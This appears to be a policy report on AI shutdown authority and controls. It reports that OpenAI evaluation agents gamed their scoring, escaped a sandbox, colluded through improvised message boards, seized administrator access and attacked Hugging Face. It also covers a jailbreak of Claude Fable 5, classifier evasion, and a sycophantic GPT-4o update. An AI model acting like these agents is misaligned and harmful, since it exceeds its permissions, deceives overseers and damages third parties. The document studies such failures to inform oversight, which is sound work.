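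Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted the worldwide shutdown, which would mean it was not an accident of poor drafting. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a post about a conversation he had that day with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the post, Amodei objected that the company could not offer the model under such a ban, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post is weak evidence of Lutnick's intent.

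#### The legal basis

US export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department usually imposes new controls through public rules. It can also impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which it need not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular customers, but never on the scale of the Anthropic directive.

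Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the grounds cited in the letter were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence uses.

Four House members questioned both grounds in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use and whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process required for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

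Using a hosted model also may not count as an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law fits the weights best, but that controlling them would affect only foreign employees with access to them. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. A ban on all foreign use goes further than controlling the weights or those answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to some of that use.

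Rozenshtein still found the legal authority plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the export question as unsettled. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the order in court, while Legion, a legal-technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued.

#### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly resorted to export controls.

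The partner was Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks independently.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

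After Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, it disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Both sides agree that Amazon got past a safeguard. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same is more persuasive than the government's warning about a cyber weapon, because the company named the models and the tasks, while the government presented its evidence verbally. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The company wrote that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but this does not address Sacks's claim that officials had asked for a fix.

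#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 US institutions regained access. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

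By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, criticises the settlement because it left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. She proposes that officials first tell the company about a flaw in confidence and give it a fixed time to make repairs, escalating only if the repairs fail. Meanwhile, the company could put the dangerous function behind extra safeguards.

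The outcome supports her view, since a filter aimed at one behaviour helped to settle a dispute that had taken two whole models offline. However, Anthropic took up to two and a half weeks to develop the filter. If the flaw had been as dangerous as Sacks described, leaving the model fully available for that long would have been reckless, so officials would still need the power to restrict a model temporarily.

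A standard would also have to define severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a jailbreak on:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to use;
- how easily others could find it.

The companies would write a scale for their own products, but officials would at least know what they had to show. Maldonado would also require the government to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. That requirement would prevent pointless shutdowns, but if applied strictly, it could stop the government from acting on any danger that several models share.

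The order also showed foreign customers that the US government could cut them off without warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality reliably, it could obey a similar order without disconnecting Americans, but foreign customers would still lose access.

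#### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed this shutdown. Nobody had interfered with a shutdown instruction, no deaths or large losses had occurred, and there was no sign that Fable 5 had hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. It had answered a user who found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's research might also count as structured testing.

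But the bill would not take away the Commerce Department's export powers. After a similar jailbreak, the department could send another letter, and none of the bill's limits would apply. To prevent another improvised shutdown, a law would have to restrict those powers or make officials follow the bill's procedure when they use them.

Lieu was one of the four House members who wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had given Anthropic the facts behind its concern and a chance to fix the problem. The bill Lieu introduced five weeks later does not require the Secretary to do either before issuing an order.

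### Political abuse, free speech and due process

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government when the Commerce Department acted. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to let its model be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, alleging that the Pentagon had retaliated against its speech and denied it due process (Batt, 2026, *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*). A federal judge found that the designation was probably unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

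Some critics suspected that the June order was part of the same campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, an investor that stood to lose if Anthropic did badly, and officials reportedly also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. None of this establishes a motive. Because the Commerce Department had published no criteria, Anthropic could not show that it had been treated differently from its competitors, nor could the government show that its rule was consistent.

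A shutdown power can also pressure companies when officials don't use it. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Companies may reasonably conclude that the framework is less voluntary than it looks. The AI Kill Switch Act could create similar pressure, because its definitions of concealment and loss of control are broad enough to include minor faults. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a threat of serious harm in both definitions.

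The free-speech objection is that officials could shut down a model to punish its developer for criticising them. The Pentagon case makes this a realistic concern, though it does not settle whether a model's answers are themselves protected speech. Supporters can correctly reply that requiring a defined incident, a report to Congress and court review would make retaliation harder to hide than it is under a private export letter, provided the definition of an incident is narrow.

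The due-process objection is that a company could lose its main product before seeing the evidence or having a chance to answer. US courts have long let officials act first in genuine emergencies if a prompt hearing follows. The bill's petition is a poor substitute for one, because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the petition and can reject it by not replying. Congress could require written reasons and an independent reviewer without slowing the shutdown, because the model would already be offline.

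### Who should make the decision

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Congress would also have to choose who applies them.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone (Kennedy) | Minutes, if it is willing | Knows its own system best | No official can order a shutdown, but officials can apply pressure |
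| A department after consultation (Lieu and Moran) | Hours or days | Depends on its staff and the company's data | Weak, because the President can dismiss the Secretary |
| A court | About a day for a temporary order, months for a full case | Relies on expert witnesses | Strong |
| An independent body | Hours if experts are on call, otherwise weeks | Potentially strong | Depends on who appoints and funds it |

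A company can act fastest because it has the records and the controls, but it loses revenue when it shuts down a popular model. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Whether or not he was right, every developer will be tempted to do so.

Leaving the decision to companies, as Kennedy proposes, could also conflict with a presidential memorandum issued in June. The memorandum requires national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. A developer might therefore need permission to use its own kill switch on a model that serves the military.

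The case for letting a government department order a shutdown is that a company might refuse to act. In an article supporting his bill, Lieu compares the power to US regulators' authority to order contaminated food and hazardous products off the market. The government's main testers of frontier models work at the Commerce Department, not at CISA, so the duty to consult could bring in their knowledge. Consultation would do little to prevent political abuse, because the President appoints all three officials involved.

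A judge is better protected from political pressure, and the Pentagon case shows that courts will examine the government's motives. It also shows that courts can be slow, since the first hearing was in March and the litigation was still going on in the summer. In June, Anthropic regained both models through negotiation in less time than many courts would need to schedule a full hearing. None of the main federal bills would have a judge make the first decision.

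Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Independent experts would establish the facts, and the government would make the decision. Amodei runs one of the companies the system would regulate, so he has an interest in its design. Still, outside assessors could have tested the central claim in the June dispute, that weaker models could do the same thing. To do this within hours, they would need access to the models before an emergency.

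Congress could also divide the decision among the company, a department and a judge. The company would have to stop a dangerous system on its own initiative, and the department could order a temporary restriction if it did not. The order would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it on the basis of an independent assessment. This would keep most of the speed of the Lieu and Moran bill and limit how long the department could act without a judge's approval. But a slow or cautious court might let a dangerous model back online before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

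## Stopping a hosted model and the agents it runs

The developer's engineers have to carry out any decision to stop a hosted model, whoever makes it. The June 2026 order showed that a company can withdraw a model from its customers within hours. A full shutdown also requires stopping the copies that the developer runs for its own research. Agents may also have left programs and accounts on machines that the developer doesn't control.

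### The shutdown sequence

Engineers would normally begin by changing a setting in the interface so that it refuses all new requests for the model. If they switched off servers first, the interface would send the traffic to the remaining copies. The new setting takes effect within seconds or minutes, but it only covers requests that pass through the developer's own interface. Customers who reach the model through a cloud company use that company's interface, and staff tools may connect to the inference servers directly. Some interfaces also redirect refused requests to an older version of the model, which does not help if that version has the same fault.

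The servers will still be working on requests they accepted earlier. During routine maintenance, engineers let a server finish its work before they stop it, but in an emergency they have to cut the work off, even if an agent is halfway through a payment. Queued work is easier to miss. A customer can submit thousands of requests for overnight processing, which wait in a queue after the interface has approved them. The servers will keep working through the queue unless someone freezes it.

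The engineers also need to revoke keys and access tokens, the temporary passes that a service issues after a login. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a token keeps working until it expires, even after the account behind it is closed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes agents that obtained tokens valid for a year from an internal software store and later stole the key that the store used to sign its tokens. Anyone with that key can make new tokens, so cancelling the old ones achieves little until engineers replace the key. Staff access needs more care, because the company has to prevent researchers from restarting the model while keeping access open for the people who are shutting it down and preserving evidence.

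Engineers can then unload the weights from the servers' memory. Data centre management software automatically replaces failed servers, and it will treat a stopped copy as a failure unless engineers first set the required number of copies to zero in every region. On a cloud partner's machines, the partner's staff may have to do this, and how fast they respond at night depends largely on the contract. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask their AI vendors for contract terms resembling a kill switch. A developer needs similar terms from the cloud providers that serve its model.

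Internal copies are probably the hardest to find. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and researchers build further models from them. By 23 July, OpenAI's responders had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the break-in. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a low-traffic one that responders had overlooked.

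A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research prototype, which may have been true of the prototype itself. But the overlooked checkpoint shows how a company could, in good faith, mistakenly confirm a full shutdown to a government department.

### Time to stop

The time to stop an AI system runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to its end:

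time to stop = detection + decision + execution

Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can respond. Decision ends when a person with the authority to stop the system gives the instruction to stop it, and execution ends when the harmful behaviour stops.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent starts sending 40 customer files a minute to the wrong address at 02:00. A monitoring program raises an alert at 03:10. The engineer on duty reads the logs, wakes her manager and waits while he consults a lawyer. At 04:40 they decide to stop the agent, and by 04:48 it has stopped.

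| Stage | Minutes | Share of total | Files sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70 | 42% | 2,800 |
| Decision | 90 | 54% | 3,600 |
| Execution | 8 | 5% | 320 |
| Total | 168 | | 6,720 |

A switch that worked twice as fast would save 160 files. If the engineer could pause the agent on her own authority within 15 minutes of the alert, the company would save 3,000. False alarms would interrupt some work, but pausing one agent causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Taking a model away from every customer is more disruptive and harder to undo, so it makes sense to require a more senior decision for that.

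If the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act set a time limit that started when the company received an order, the limit would cover only the last eight minutes of this example.

Since the break-in, OpenAI has set targets for the earlier stages. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

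Requiring a pause in cases of doubt is an improvement, because uncertain staff otherwise tend to leave the system running. But agents can still do a lot in an hour. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. The targets also don't cover behaviour that the monitors miss.

### What agents leave behind

An agent can start programs that keep running after the model is stopped, like the script that corrupted the customer database. It can also schedule a task for the following week, create an account, pass the account's password to another program, or start further agents, perhaps on another company's model. To stop an agent properly, a company has to find and deal with all of these.

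Stopping agents requires an inventory of them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that one central system issue and track the identities and permissions of all an organisation's agents. Each agent should have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. If ten agents share a password, revoking it stops all ten, and the logs may not show which one caused the damage.

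The framework also recommends narrow, non-transferable permissions that expire after a set time or at the end of a session. Expiry works even when nobody has noticed a problem. If an overlooked agent's credentials last an hour and it can't renew them, it can't log in again after that hour.

MDDI announced the first version of Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

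In the United States, NIST is at an earlier stage. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys and make logs tamper-proof. One existing standard they list, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, automates creating and removing identities across several systems. A company could use it to remove an agent's accounts from a dozen services without deleting each one by hand.

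The paper consists mostly of questions, and the planned result is a nonbinding practice guide with worked examples. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session on the project's next steps.

Neither document solves the problem of agents that start other agents. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty when an agent creates sub-agents. If a sub-agent has its own credentials, stopping its parent may not stop it. A company could make a sub-agent's permissions end with its parent's, but this works only on systems that recognise the link between them, so it would not cover an outside service that the agent has brought in to help.

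Reversing an agent's actions is easier if the company plans for it before giving the agent a task. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos divides support tickets by how serious and reversible the work is. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without a human engineer, because every action on them can be undone. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This limits automation but leaves less to repair after a stop, although data that an agent has already sent to a stranger can't be retrieved.

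The company also needs a fallback for the agent's work. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do a task by hand once agents have taken it over, which would make managers more reluctant to use the switch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident tested most of these controls at once. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

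OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

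In its timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

#### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

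On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal software store. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The responders then rebuilt the store with some protections and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

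#### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems using login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in the company's software. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The company did not know whose model had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

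OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking its internal infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

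OpenAI began the shutdown 11 days and about 17 hours after the first outside access on 8 July. Detection took 98% of that time. If the delay is measured from the alert of 27 June, however, most of it looks like a failure of decision-making, because OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour and let the evaluations continue.

Neither calculation measures how long the attack on Hugging Face lasted, because OpenAI's shutdown did not end it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many agent runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. Hugging Face then contained the remaining activity. In its first statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but added that OpenAI's security team had discovered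 the anomalous activity internally. OpenAI's later timeline shows that this discovery came six days after the intrusion ended.

#### Cleaning up

Responders still had work to do after ending the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. An agent had created one of those accounts at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

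The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure also relied on material left by earlier agents. Agents running on a different unreleased model found this key material in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the research model after the Hugging Face attack would therefore not have been enough unless someone also found and removed what its agents had left behind.

### Which controls would have helped

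The simplest effective control would have been a rule to pause when in doubt. Under OpenAI's new policy, the alert of 27 June might have led to a pause, because the network scanning was real. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented later ones, since OpenAI launched the evaluation again in July. But pausing all cyber evaluations until the company understood what the agents had done to the software store would have at least delayed the July runs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

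Better monitoring would probably have helped too. OpenAI says its current system, which examines agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have left ample time for a decision process that takes an hour. The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it about its own product after learning what to look for. It is still plausible, since the agents openly described their cheating in their reasoning.

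Individual identities and credentials would have helped less. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the software store, so responders could not revoke it for one agent alone. With separate credentials, they could have identified and blocked the first agents that misbehaved. But agents later created administrator accounts, which would not have appeared in a central inventory. Comparing the inventory with the accounts that existed could have exposed them.

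So many agents were running that a separate switch for each one would have been of little use. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by agent type, task or kind of workload. Such tools might have shortened the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs, although by then it was too late for them to help Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no way to stop them, and it didn't know which developer to call. NIST's project would not have changed this, because Booth and colleagues' initial scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This gap is serious but hard to close, since an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself honestly.

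The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident either, because it excludes structured testing and may not reach unreleased models. Its sponsors introduced it in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). But the draft on Lieu's U.S. House of Representatives website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain why it fits the case poorly. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a pre-release model, which makes it easier to argue that the bill would cover the incident, but the exclusion for testing would still apply.

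An emergency order would have come too late even if the bill had applied, because the Secretary has to address it to a particular company. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

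## Disabling one function with controls around the model

A developer that knows which behaviour is dangerous can often block it and leave the rest of the model running. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 ended with a new filter aimed at one technique. Such controls restrict what reaches the model, what comes out of it and what it can act on, without changing its weights.

### Seven controls

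The simplest control is to remove a tool. In agent mode, the program that runs the model's commands works from a list of permitted tools. If an engineer deletes the web browser from that list, the model can no longer use it, whatever the user types, because the block doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions. Engineers do have to check whether another tool can do the same job. If the programmer's company had removed its agent's database tool but left the terminal, the agent might have reached the database from there with a saved password.

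A skill such as writing attack code isn't an item developers can delete from a list, so they block it with a classifier, a filter that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. The classifier has to recognise the skill in any language, wording or disguise.

The times below assume that the developer built the control beforehand.

| Control | What it stops | Time to apply or reverse | How it fails |
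|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or permission | Actions through that tool | Seconds or minutes | The agent uses another tool, or a person carries out the steps |
| Disabling a product feature | One route to a function | Minutes online; longer if users must update an app | Other routes stay open |
| Blocking requests with a classifier | Requests the classifier recognises | Minutes; days or weeks to train a new one | It misses disguised requests and blocks harmless ones |
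| Limiting speed or computing power | Large volumes of work | Minutes | A few answers may be enough to do harm; attackers can use many accounts |
| Restricting some users | Those users' requests | Minutes | Blocked users open or steal other accounts |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | The stronger model's help with those requests | Minutes, if the weaker model has spare capacity | The classifier misses the request, or the weaker model is good enough |
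| Returning to an earlier version | Faults that the update introduced | Hours to a day | The old version has the same fault; users lose the update's improvements |

### The deployment-corrections ladder

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts such measures into five categories, from limits on individual users to full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act borrows the paper's term and calls its optional list of measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

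| Category in the paper | Examples | Place in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking some users, or keeping access only for approved ones | Required for accounts and users that pose a risk |
| Frequency limits | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | A measure to consider |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering answers, shortening the text a model can take in, ending customers' fine-tuning, limiting autonomy | A measure to consider |
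| Use-case restrictions | Banning high-stakes uses, limiting tools | Partly required, through the ability to suspend a risky "use pattern" |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting its power, destroying it | Required, but a company under an emergency order must preserve the weights |

The Act requires the measures at either end of the range and leaves most of those in between to the Secretary. It also lists moving users to a backup system or an earlier version as a measure to consider. O'Brien and colleagues treat backups mainly as something a developer arranges with its customers before it has to cut them off.

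The optional framework has the advantage of applying earlier than the Act's emergency orders. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, it would apply once there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, whereas an emergency order requires an incident to have occurred. Without the framework, the main tool for acting early is the required ability to suspend risky accounts and use patterns.

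O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine measures rather than work through them one at a time. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and some users use them to destabilise politics and steal trade secrets. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. This stops most agents from running for long without making the model less capable.

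The paper recommends automatic triggers where failures spread fast, and manual ones where monitoring might miss the problem or the decision needs careful thought. It adds that companies may hesitate more to intervene as other businesses come to depend on their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

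### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two corrections to a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update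 after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The rollback took only one of the roughly five days between the first release and the full withdrawal, and detecting the problem took longer. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

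OpenAI's update combined changes that drew on user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI could not switch off one faulty component, so it went back to the previous version and gave up all the changes. This worked because the previous version did not have the fault. Going back would not remove a dangerous skill that the older model also had.

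### Grok's image editing

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X could ask the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), these requests produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

xAI, Grok's developer, first restricted who could use its image feature. By 9 January, only paying subscribers could generate and edit images through Grok on X, but the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature on X but didn't limit what subscribers could do with it.

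On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. X also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, and kept the subscription requirement as an "extra layer of protection" (Channels TV, 2026).

The restrictions worked only in part. Nine reporters tested them after the announcement for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, published on 3 February. Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request, even when the reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. A filter normally can't tell from a photograph whether someone has consented, but here the reporters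 had supplied that information.

Other reports of failure are harder to interpret. Desmarais (2026) describes a think tank's analysis that found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of Grok content from mid-January. But Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, and an explicit image does not necessarily show a real person. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the deepfakes were still on the platform, which may be partly because old ones had not been deleted.

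The company, by then called SpaceXAI, added further restrictions in Britain after talks with the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to Tabahriti's *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*, published in October, UK users can no longer generate, view or share pornography with Grok's image tools. This ban is much broader than the one on undressing real people, and probably easier to enforce, because a filter only has to recognise pornography. That month, Ofcom said in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that it had yet to determine whether X had complied with its legal duties.

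X's January statement named the Grok account, and the improvement appeared there. If the developer had put an effective filter directly in front of the image model, it would have covered the account, the chatbot and the app.

### Claude Fable 5's request routing

Anthropic put its filters in front of the whole model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ mainly in these filters. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and for work on frontier language models. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

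Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a low-compute detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The filter then combines the two results to determine whether to block the conversation. Only a small part of the traffic needs the second check, which takes more compute.

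The routing withholds the skills that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. In one test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 without the safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the danger, but the routing would achieve much less for a task that both models can do.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions disrupted by mistake is lower. But the average hides large differences between users. A novelist might never trigger the filter, while a biologist would trigger it constantly, because Anthropic chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever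 seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" led to a downgrade, though the model answered it normally a short time later.

Because attacks are rare, even an excellent filter mostly diverts users who are not attacking anyone. Suppose a million sessions include 100 real attacks, and the filter diverts 5% of all sessions. Even if it catches every attack, 49,900 of the 50,000 diverted sessions are harmless. Diversion is better for these users than refusal because they still get an answer from a capable model, but it makes outside testing harder. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

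Anthropic had planned to hide one of the restrictions from users. Fable 5 would have given weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), listed methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. A programmer who received poor code could not have known whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had limited it. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits within days with the same visible switch to Opus 4.8.

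### How much the filters miss

The main weakness of all these controls is that they leave the capability in the model. If developers can block a skill only by recognising requests for it, the control fails whenever the filter misses a request.

Anthropic's results vary greatly with how hard the tester tries to evade the safeguards. When Fable 5 attempted to build attacks on the software engine behind the Chrome browser without trying to evade them, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It took an average of 27 turns to flag them, so it often had to process a good deal of the work before detecting the attack.

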